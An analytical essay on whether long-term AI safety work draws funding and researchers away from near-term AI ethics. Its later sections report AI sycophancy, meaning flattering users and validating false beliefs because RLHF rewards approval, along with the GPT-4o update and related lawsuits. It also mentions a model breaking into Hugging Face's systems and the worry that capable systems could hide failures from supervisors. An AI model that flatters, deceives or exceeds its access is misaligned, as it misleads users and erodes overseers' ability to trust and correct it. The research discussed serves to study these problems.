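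Charities that plan around such promises take a real risk. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recalls the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which left non-profits close to the effective altruism movement without grants they had counted on. (Effective altruists try to find the causes where a donation does most good, and many of them give priority to AI safety.)

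### Why separate donors lower displacement

The same displacement rate that applies to news articles can be worked out for money. Suppose several donors pay for long-term work. Let s be each donor's share of the total, and p the part of each dollar that this donor would otherwise have spent on near-term AI risks. Then

displacement rate = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + …

Suppose a hypothetical programme on long-term AI risks receives $100 million. Of this, $90 million comes from donors who would otherwise have given it to global health or farm animal causes. The other $10 million comes from general foundations that would have spent half of it on near-term AI risks. The displacement rate is (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.05, so near-term work loses five cents for each dollar the programme receives. If general foundations had funded the whole programme, near-term work would have lost 50 cents per dollar.

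Coefficient Giving looks much more like the first group. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community. If it stopped funding AI safety, the money would most likely go to malaria charities and chicken welfare rather than to work on algorithmic bias, which has never been one of its main causes.

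Even those other causes don't seem to have lost money in absolute terms. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up more than 50% from the year before, which implies roughly $670 million in 2024. If the totals and the AI figures count grants in the same way, AI safety's share rose from about a quarter to about a third, while funding for everything else grew from about $500 million to $650 million. Funding for those causes might have grown faster without the AI grants. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving also raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion.

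Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. If so, money it didn't spend on AI safety might go unspent until staff had time to grant it. It also turns down proposals it considers good in order to concentrate on its most important bets, so staff time isn't the only limit on its grants.

Coefficient Giving is known for its interest in catastrophic risks, but its budget overlaps a little with near-term work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient Giving for research and policy work on how advances in AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The funder expected to spend $10 million to $30 million, at least as much as Humanity AI's open call. Some of that work will concern risks that are near-term by most definitions.

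The formula leaves out two indirect effects. The first is on pay. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for talented people, and a small organisation living on grants of $500,000 may be unable to match them. Near-term work could then lose staff even if it kept all its donors. The second effect is on donors who had not given to AI causes before. Some foundations might decide that AI already has enough money, while others might start giving because they dislike how the existing money is spent. Humanity AI's founders presented it as a way for ordinary Americans, and not just a few technology billionaires, to influence AI, which suggests that the billionaires' wealth helped to motivate them. If so, p could even be negative for part of the long-term money.

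### Where one budget covers both

The two agendas can compete for money when a single institution funds both. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation is one of the few clear cases among private funders. It backed the AI Safety Fund in 2023 and later became a founding partner of Humanity AI. Its programme staff could have put the AI Safety Fund money into Humanity AI instead. But near-term work could not have lost much, because the whole AI Safety Fund was only a little over $10 million and had at least eight backers.

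One large OpenAI Foundation programme covers both agendas. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes its four parts: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and studying how AI affects young people. The third is the classic long-term topic, and the fourth is a near-term one. When Zaremba wrote, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, and it expected to invest over $1 billion across several programmes within a year. Money spent on keeping models under control could now, at least in principle, have gone to research on young people instead.

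However, a group that started with long-term risks has widened its interests to include children and jobs, which is not the change critics feared. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that its early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, and that they now see this as "only one part of the puzzle". Zaremba doesn't say in the essay how the money will be divided among the four parts, so a token sum for young people would still fit the description.

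The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American non-profits that share $50 million from the foundation to explore how AI could help with housing advice, the arts, local news and other things. This work is near-term, but it is mainly about AI's uses, and a critic of the AI industry would not regard it as a substitute for investigating AI's harms.

Anthropic has made similar choices. When it announced its fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), it gave the example of AI's effect on workers, a subject to which it had already committed $200 million. It has also set up a $5 million programme to fund studies of how AI affects users' wellbeing. One percent of Anthropic's fund, about $740 million, would exceed everything Humanity AI has promised over five years. It is unclear whether near-term groups would accept money from a company they may need to criticise.

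Governments and universities also fund both agendas from shared budgets. A computer science department with one post to fill must choose between a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher, unless it finds a candidate who does both. If an outside donor pays for a new alignment centre, the department's own budget is unaffected at first. But the centre may later need rooms, doctoral places and permanent posts, which the university would have to divert from other uses.

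Congress sets the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) each year. The agency pays for much of American university research in computing and has funded both agendas. In 2019 it started a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, with each partner promising up to $10 million over three years. In 2023 it opened one on the safety of systems that learn from data, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. The dates alone don't show that safety replaced fairness, because the fairness programme was always meant to last three years. The outside money also made the choice between the two less stark, though it gave both donors some influence over what a public agency studied.

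The British government has put far more money into an institute whose remit leans towards severe risks, which raises the question of what else its staff could have studied.

### Cuts to American research grants

Research on bias in the United States has lost public money since 2025 because of Trump administration policy, not because of the extinction warnings. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. In April the NSF said it would end awards that did not match its priorities, and gave diversity programmes and research on misinformation as examples. It cancelled more than 1,000 grants that spring, though a court later ordered it to restore some of them.

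Studies of biased algorithms were exposed to these cuts because they often examine how a system treats people of different races or sexes. It is difficult to say how much of this research stopped, because the NSF has no separate budget item for AI bias and many relevant projects are part of larger grants on education, health or computing. Researchers may also have dropped the subject from new applications or described it in other words, and a list of cancelled grants would not show either change.

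The administration objected to what it saw as left-wing politics in science, and its objection had nothing to do with whether AI might kill everyone. AI safety did not benefit either. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in outside partners of its AI Safety Institute, and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. A third party caused this setback for both communities, so it is not evidence for the distraction argument.

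Cuts to public grants could affect how the two agendas compete in future. AI safety has rich private donors who can make up for the lost money. Research on bias depends more on universities and public agencies, so the same cut probably does it more lasting damage.

### Is the total amount of giving fixed?

If the total given to charity were fixed, a successful appeal for one cause would have to take money from others. Economists have tested this using disasters, which create a sudden need largely unrelated to how generous people already felt.

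Deryugina and Marx (2021), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used American tax data to test whether donations prompted by deadly tornadoes reduce giving to other charities. They looked at households more than 20 miles from a tornado's path, because people nearer to it might have lost income or needed help themselves. Donations from these areas rose by over $1 million for each person killed. If giving were fixed, other charities should have received about that much less from these areas. Deryugina and Marx found no such drop, and their results imply that at most 16 cents of each extra dollar came from other charities.

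In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) studied major disaster appeals in Britain. They tracked the same donors' gifts to many charities over time, so they could tell whether other causes lost money or received it earlier or later. The appeals changed when donors gave to other charities, but they also raised total giving, so donors were not dividing a fixed budget.

These are good reasons to doubt that one person's donation to AI safety must reduce what they give to other good causes, but they apply less to foundations. Most households have no charity budget and can give more by spending a little less on something else, while a foundation's board usually decides in advance how much to pay out in a year. Within that year, money for a new programme on extinction has to come from other programmes or from reserves, though the board may cut its work on the arts before its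 work on AI bias.

Two AI charities are also far more alike than tornado relief and most other causes, so a donor who has just supported one might feel that they have "done" AI for the year. Or a first gift could lead the donor to read about the subject and support a second group. Neither study can show which happens, because both combine all other charities, and a loss confined to one small field would barely affect the average.

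Funding is likely to grow. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market debuts of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. AsiaOne cites an estimate that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Even a small part of that would be far more than both AI agendas receive now. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, warned that giving money away well is hard and does not happen automatically. A large increase in donations could therefore make experienced staff scarcer.

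### The complaint that long-term work is better funded

People on the ethics side often complain that the safety side has more resources of every kind, which Bristow and colleagues summarise as a "resource imbalance". Critics see the AI safety community as better organised, more successful at recruiting students and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, while some who warned about algorithmic harms struggled to raise money at all. Bristow and colleagues add that people on the safety side sometimes dispute whether the imbalance exists.

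In philanthropy, attention to long-term AI risks does come at the expense of near-term ones in 2026. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, at least ten times the $100 million a year that Humanity AI's pledge averages. The gap was much less obvious in 2024, when Coefficient Giving committed $168 million. Not long before, the ten foundations had promised more than $200 million for current harms, though over an unknown number of years.

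The size of the gap depends on what one counts. On the near-term side, the ten-to-one comparison leaves out company spending on filtering abuse and testing products for bias, the salaries of university researchers who study fairness, and Anthropic's $200 million for research on jobs. On the long-term side, it leaves out AI companies' safety teams. A complete count might show a smaller gap, or even a reversed one, but most of the missing near-term money belongs to institutions that critics don't regard as independent. The philanthropic gap is the relevant one for a group that wants to sue an AI company or campaign against one.

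However, the gap in funding between the two agendas does not show how much money was diverted from one to the other. Suppose near-term groups get $100 million, and long-term groups get $1 billion from people who would otherwise have paid for malaria nets. Near-term groups would have had $100 million either way, so the displacement rate is zero. Now suppose each side gets $100 million, but half of the long-term money came from a foundation that closed its programme on bias to provide it. The displacement rate is then a half, even though funding is equal.

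To show that money was diverted, a critic would need cases like that closed programme, or evidence that funders' growing concern about extinction led them to reject near-term applicants. The funders' announcements contain no obvious example, but foundations publicise the grants they make and seldom the applications they reject. Interviews with programme officers, or a comparison of applications and awards before and after 2023, would be a better test.

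The funding imbalance can do harm even if nobody diverted any money. Money buys policy staff, polling and advertising, so the better-funded side has an advantage when both compete for senators' time. In 2026, Canelakes reported that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is five times what Humanity AI had awarded in joint grants by May. Some of the safeguards may also help with near-term harms, but the donor has more say than DAIR in which ones come first.

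The distinction also affects what critics should ask for. If long-term donors had taken money from near-term work, the remedy would be to return some of it or spend less. If they are just richer, persuading them to spend less on AI safety would mostly benefit their other causes, and near-term groups would do better to seek new donors. These could include Anthropic's employees and founders, who have yet to decide where most of their money will go.

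## Researchers' time and choice of field

A researcher who spends an afternoon testing a model for deception cannot spend it auditing hiring software, while a donor can sometimes find more money for a second cause. Some projects, such as work on chatbots that flatter their users, address both long-term and near-term risks. For all other work, the trade-off looks more certain for researchers' time than for anything else the two agendas compete for.

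A researcher who spends an afternoon on AI safety can't spend it on AI ethics, but ethics loses that time only if the researcher would otherwise have worked on it. Someone who joins an AI safety group might otherwise have built advertising software or stayed in physics. Ethics could have lost people to safety if established ethics researchers switched fields, or if students who would otherwise have gone into ethics chose safety instead.

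### Papers in both fields

If AI safety had grown mainly at the expense of AI ethics, the number of papers on fairness should have fallen as the number on safety rose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly counts for six conferences, four on AI in general and two on AI ethics. The counts are based on keywords, and one paper can fall under several topics.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
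|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 |

The number of papers on fairness and bias grew by 118% in the two years after the extinction warnings, almost as fast as the number on security and safety, which grew by 132%. Work on transparency and explainability, which researchers of near-term and long-term risks both study, stagnated. "Security and safety" also includes defences against ordinary misuse, so much of its growth may have little to do with extinction.

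Fairness research might still have grown faster without competition from safety research. At the four general conferences, all these topics together have made up around 8% of accepted papers since 2019, apart from a temporary peak at one conference. If reviewers had an informal sense of how many such papers a conference should take, each extra safety paper would make it harder for a fairness paper to get in. But reviewers judge papers one at a time, and the steady share may be a coincidence.

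Much of the recent growth seems to have come from China. Stanford HAI attributes 812 of the 2025 papers to China, up from 322 the year before, while the American total fell from 788 to 394. The reversal is so sudden that the method of assigning papers to countries may have changed. If the figures are even roughly right, the newest papers come more from researchers in China than from American ethicists who changed their minds.

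The most detailed study of the two groups is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one safety or ethics keyword and that a language model judged to be mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

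The two fields look almost exactly equal in size, but this depends partly on which papers Roytburg and Miller counted. The two main ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of them. The study leaves out preprints because they skip peer review and often reappear as conference papers, but safety relies on preprints more heavily than ethics does. It also lacks the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest general conferences, which were not yet available.

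### How separate the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection and linked any two who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join people from the same group, was 83.1%. It would have been only about 50% if these authors had found their co-authors at random, so they strongly preferred to work with their own side.

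However, the figure seems to leave out the 51% of the 4,564 authors who counted as "mixed" because their papers matched terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also give separate rates for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%), and these fit exactly with the overall 83.1% if links to mixed authors are ignored. Out of every 1,000 remaining links, about 469 would join two safety authors, 362 would join two ethics authors and 169 would cross between the fields. That gives 469 ÷ (469 + 169) = 73.5% for safety, 362 ÷ (362 + 169) = 68.2% for ethics, and (469 + 362) ÷ 1,000 = 83.1% overall.

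Someone who wrote about fairness until 2022 and about safety afterwards would have papers in both fields, count as mixed, and be left out of the calculation. The figure is therefore poor evidence that few people switch.

The 2,328 mixed authors did not all switch fields. One paper is enough to classify an author as mixed, however many others they have written, and the keywords are crude: "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, while "transparency" is on the ethics list. The analysis also pools all six years, so it doesn't show which field an author worked in first. A better test would take everyone who published on fairness before 2023 and calculate what share of their later papers were about safety.

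Roytburg and Miller also measured the distance between researchers by co-authorship. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two who haven't but share a co-author are two steps apart.

| Pairs of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics and ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| Safety and ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

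When they reassigned the labels at random, 21.5% of cross-field pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% with the real labels. They took the difference as evidence of a divide between the fields. But an ethics author is even less likely to be within five steps of another ethics author (15.0%) than of a safety author. The ethics community is itself loosely connected, perhaps because it includes lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists who seldom write together.

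The 21.5% benchmark also seems too high. The rates in the table average 18.6% across all pairs of authors who each belong to only one field, so the random relabelling probably included the mixed authors, who tend to be better connected because they have written more. Against 18.6%, the shortfall is 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.6. At seven steps, cross-field pairs were not significantly less connected than pairs within a field.

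### Whether a few people hold the fields together

*Mind the Gap!* also claims that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains.

Most of this apparent fragility is common to co-authorship networks, in which a few prolific people with many collaborators usually lie on the quickest route between almost any two groups. When the same network was labelled at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. The actual safety and ethics labels add about five percentage points, which is statistically significant but small.

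The same goes for Roytburg and Miller's test of deleting the 100 best-connected authors. The top 1%'s share of the chains fell from 58.0% to zero, but it did so in the randomly labelled networks too. Their better evidence is that homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8% when they removed those 100 people, and to 90.7% when they removed 400. The best-connected authors do seem to work across the divide more than others, but 400 people are nearly a tenth of the network, too many to call a handful.

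### What it takes to change subject

Better evidence on switching topics comes from outside AI. The economist Kyle Myers studied grant competitions at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, that were limited to narrow topics such as childhood brain tumours. Each competition offered $2 million to $3 million. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply varied with the money available and with how close their earlier work was to the topic.

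Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, used scientists' decisions about whether to apply for grants to estimate that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change the content of their research by 30%, far more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Similarity between the grant topic and a scientist's past work affected decisions to apply much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

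Winning a grant temporarily changed what scientists worked on. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) found a "pivot penalty" for scientists who do switch, meaning that their research has less impact the further they move from their previous work. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences could explain some of the penalty. The reviewer also wanted more attention to the benefits of changing direction. Whatever its cause, though, a drop in impact is a deterrent to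 someone deciding whether to move.

These findings make it unlikely that many established ethics researchers moved into safety research after 2023. But changing subject is probably easier in AI than in medicine. A biologist may need new equipment and staff, whereas a computer scientist who has tested language models for bias can test them for deception with much the same skills. A sociologist who studies how welfare offices use algorithms would find the move much harder. Ethics researchers with technical training are therefore more likely to move into safety than those without it.

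Even a few departures could matter. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that targeted grants tended to attract more productive scientists, whose output may more than offset the grants' extra cost to the funder. If well-funded safety programmes also attract such people, ethics could lose a larger share of its output than of its researchers.

Ethics researchers may also have stayed in their own field but changed what they wrote about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested something close to this by measuring how similar the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers were each year. The two fields were converging, mainly because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. If warnings about extinction had drawn ethics researchers away from their usual subjects, ethics papers should have become more like safety papers instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the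 recent convergence may be due to AI writing tools, which make prose more alike.

The barriers that keep researchers from leaving ethics also stop knowledge from passing between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers who keep to their own side can end up "rediscovering" the other side's ideas. Time spent this way is lost to both agendas, even if interest in extinction doesn't grow. Roytburg and Miller mention that the barriers persist partly because engineers often find recommendations from ethics, such as calls for justice or inclusivity, too vague to build into a system.

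### Students and newcomers

Students have little expertise to lose by choosing safety over ethics, so safety can draw them away more easily than it can established researchers. Students are also mostly missing from the network analysis, which left out the 16,126 of 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection who had only one paper in it. Of these, 8,401 had written a safety paper, 6,261 an ethics paper and 1,464 a mixed one. Safety had about a third more one-paper authors than ethics, despite having slightly fewer papers. Safety papers may have longer lists of authors, however, and some of the one-paper authors are senior people who contributed once.

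The safety side has an organised route for newcomers. MATS, a non-profit, pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies and research groups for about three months. In summer 2026, it offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. This is far less than the $4 million that Myers estimated for redirecting an established scientist, though the two aren't directly comparable, because Myers's figure covers research costs as well as the scientist's own reward. Still, recruiting students is probably a cheaper way to get more safety researchers than persuading professors to change fields.

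Demand for places is high. MATS received 2,203 applications for that summer and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7% (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*). About 26% of the applicants had applied before (MATS, *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*). MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three.

Most people who get into a fellowship stay in the field. MATS's *We build the field of AI safety* reports that 79% of the program's 700 or more alumni now work in AI safety and security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, gives a similar figure, around 80%. It also found that over 10% went on to a second fellowship, which suggests that some struggle to find a permanent job.

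None of this shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. The compiler of the nine-fellowship data was still looking for collaborators to study that question. A rough calculation shows how much the answer matters. Three cohorts of 120 make 360 fellows a year. If 10% would otherwise have gone into ethics, the field would lose 36 people a year, or 180 over five years. If only 1% would have, it would lose 18 over five years. A loss of 180 would be large for a field in which Roytburg and Miller found only 1,003 authors who had two or more papers and had published only on ethics.

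Applicants to MATS could choose more than one track, and about three quarters included the "empirical" one, which involves experiments on AI models. MATS based half of their score on research skills, 35% on technical ability (mostly machine learning and software engineering) and 15% on soft skills. It reduced the research score by 15% for people whose experience was in an adjacent area and by 40% for those from a distant one. People who score well on these criteria can usually get a job at a technology company, so ethics is only one of their alternatives and perhaps not the most likely.

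Competition with ethics for people is probably stronger in policy. A law graduate who wants to regulate AI could work on deepfakes or on catastrophic risk, and may well choose whichever field offers a paid place first. Of the 445 applicants who chose the policy and strategy track, 17 received an offer.

The 2,077 people who got no offer complicate the estimate further. If MATS doubled in size, many of the new places would go to people who already wanted to work on safety, rather than to people drawn from ethics. But some of those it now rejects may go into ethics as a second choice, and a larger programme would keep them in safety. A new ethics fellowship could likewise recruit people whom safety programmes had turned away, with little loss to safety research.

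A fellowship also helps with hiring. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni about how the programme had helped them, better research or technical skills came up 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times. Successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the survey probably overstates the programme's benefits. But for a student undecided between the two fields, a mentor at a leading AI company and a well-known name on a résumé are good reasons to choose safety, and may influence the choice more than any article about extinction. Fellowships cost money, so the safety side's richer donors give it an advantage in offering them.

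AI companies compete with both fields for researchers. In a 2024 analysis, MATS listed three early alumni who had gone on to work on AI capabilities, two of them on the team at Anthropic that trains its models from scratch. These are only three cases, but they show that newcomers can leave safety research for the work that many safety researchers worry about.

Counts of people in AI safety can also make it look as if people have moved into the field when nobody has. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 25 full-time posts at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In a comment on the analysis, a staff member at the centre said they thought perhaps a quarter of this work was relevant to governing highly advanced AI, since the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics. If a count like this rises because it includes more ethics centres, AI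 safety will appear to be growing even though the same people are doing the same work.

MATS says that a few thousand people work full-time on AI safety and that the field should be more than ten times larger. That would require tens of thousands of recruits. Even if every ethics researcher switched to safety, they would make up less than half of those recruits, because Roytburg and Miller found only 7,264 authors, including one-time contributors, who had written solely about ethics. Most would have to come from the rest of computer science, other professions, or students who have not chosen a subject.

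Some of those students may choose neither field and take jobs improving online advertisements, for example, which would be a loss to both near-term and long-term work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that the hostility between the two sides will confuse and alienate newcomers, and that fewer people with fresh perspectives will join.

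## Flattering chatbots and other problems both agendas study

People who think the agendas are complementary often point to problems that matter to both, since research on them can serve both. A good example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Families blame it for deaths and breakdowns, and safety researchers had suggested it before those cases as an example of how training can go wrong.

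### How training on approval produces flattery

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. It trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The procedure doesn't directly check whether an answer is true, so truth affects the training only as far as raters notice and prefer it.

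Raters prefer true answers, other things being equal, but they also prefer answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic uses for RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

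Training can magnify a small bias like this, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how. Suppose a user states a false belief, and let P be the share of raters who prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the mistake. In the standard model of preferences, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer higher by

reward gap = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

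If 60% of raters prefer agreement, the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If every agreeing answer gets one reward and every correction gets another, training then changes the odds that the chatbot agrees:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes the chatbot towards high rewards. The table uses invented starting points and the 60% preference.

| Chance of agreeing before training | After weak training (β = 1) | After stronger training (β = 3) | After very strong training (β = 10) |
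|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 59% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 37% |

A mild preference for agreement among raters can therefore make a chatbot almost certain to agree with the user. As the second row shows, a chatbot is harder to push towards flattery if it is already sure of the facts. Raters can also prevent the problem without rejecting flattery every time, because the reward depends on the average of the log odds. If they preferred agreement by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but preferred the correction by 999 to 1 in the tenth, the reward model would favour corrections on average.

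Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models scored agreeing replies higher on average than correcting ones for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Across all the questions, the chatbot was more sycophantic after RLHF training than before it.

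The effect on finished products could be large. Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer could reduce a chatbot's accuracy by up to 27%. These models are very old, but Shapira and colleagues cite 2025 research that still found sycophancy in leading systems.

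### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

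OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The buttons may be an especially risky source of feedback because the person who rates the answer also asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic, since a user with a false belief will tend to like answers that confirm it, while an independent rater may not hold that belief. They did not test the conjecture, but it fits what happened at OpenAI.

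OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, so the company was using approval to test a model it had trained to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The episode gives critics of long-term concerns some of their better evidence. OpenAI had formal tests for whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but no formal pre-release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company admitted that it reviewed general behaviour less rigorously than the severe risks it was already tracking.

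This doesn't quite show that the severe risks displaced the everyday ones. OpenAI also tested for deception, a central worry in AI safety, but mostly used the results to track overall progress rather than to block a launch. It had also failed to notice how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. After the rollback, it added tests for sycophancy and promised that problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a release. Some near-term and long-term concerns therefore became part of the release process at the same time.

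### Lawsuits over delusions and self-harm

In November 2025 seven lawsuits in California alleged that ChatGPT had driven people, including some with no history of mental illness, to suicide and harmful delusions. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs, six adults and one teenager, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. These claims concern GPT-4o as a whole, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The withdrawn update was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for harm that developed over months.

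A month later, attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbots. Their letter (2025) listed deaths, hospital admissions for psychosis and sexual conversations with children. It had 42 signatories from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), which covers Kentucky's suit against Character.AI the following month. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for information about sycophancy, advertising and the treatment of minors and older people (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it took the states' concerns seriously and already had measures to protect its customers.

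Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly accuse it of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent.

In the same complaints, the states also raise long-term concerns. They warn of "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and cite the July incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also accuse the company of breaking a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. This is probably OpenAI's 2023 promise to set aside a fifth of its computing power for controlling AI far more capable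 than people.

The states included both long-term and near-term concerns in one lawsuit, which would be odd if the two simply competed for prosecutors' attention. Evidence about either helps to show that OpenAI exaggerated its products' safety. But prosecutors' time is limited, and most of the states' examples are about physical harm and things that lead to it.

### An old hypothesis and a present harm

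Safety researchers see sycophancy as a case of a misspecified goal. A company wants honest and helpful answers, but it can measure approval more easily, so it trains for approval. Sharma and colleagues trace the worry to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy. She suggested that models trained on human judgments might learn to exploit the judges. A chatbot that praises a bad poem is doing this in a small way. Safety researchers fear that a much more capable system could do it by concealing failures its supervisors lack the skill to detect.

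Flattering chatbots give safety researchers a real example, from widely used products, of a flaw in the goal whose growth they can measure as training intensifies. They also give people concerned with near-term harms an explanation they can use against companies. In their letter to AI companies, the attorneys general cited Sharma and colleagues, along with OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, to argue that RLHF could endanger users. Nearly all of Sharma's co-authors worked at Anthropic, which received the letter.

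The research may also produce a remedy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.41, exactly enough to cancel the raters' bias. They have not tested the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The National Science Foundation, the US Navy's research office and two non-profits interested in advanced AI funded the research. If those non-profits would otherwise have paid for something of no use to chatbot users, near-term work gained from long-term funding, and the displacement rate for that money was below zero.

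The two sides need somewhat different remedies, however. Shapira and colleagues could identify false beliefs because they used quiz questions with known answers. The long-term danger is greatest where nobody knows the answer, so a penalty that depends on known answers is of little help there.

Some near-term harms fall outside the research too. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT led Mathias Habib, a healthy 15-year-old, "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. He died by suicide. If this account is right, the chatbot did more than agree with a belief he already had, so a penalty on agreement might not have protected him. In sorting the risks that each field studies, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put sycophancy under safety and emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics, so protecting Habib would have taken work from both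 fields.

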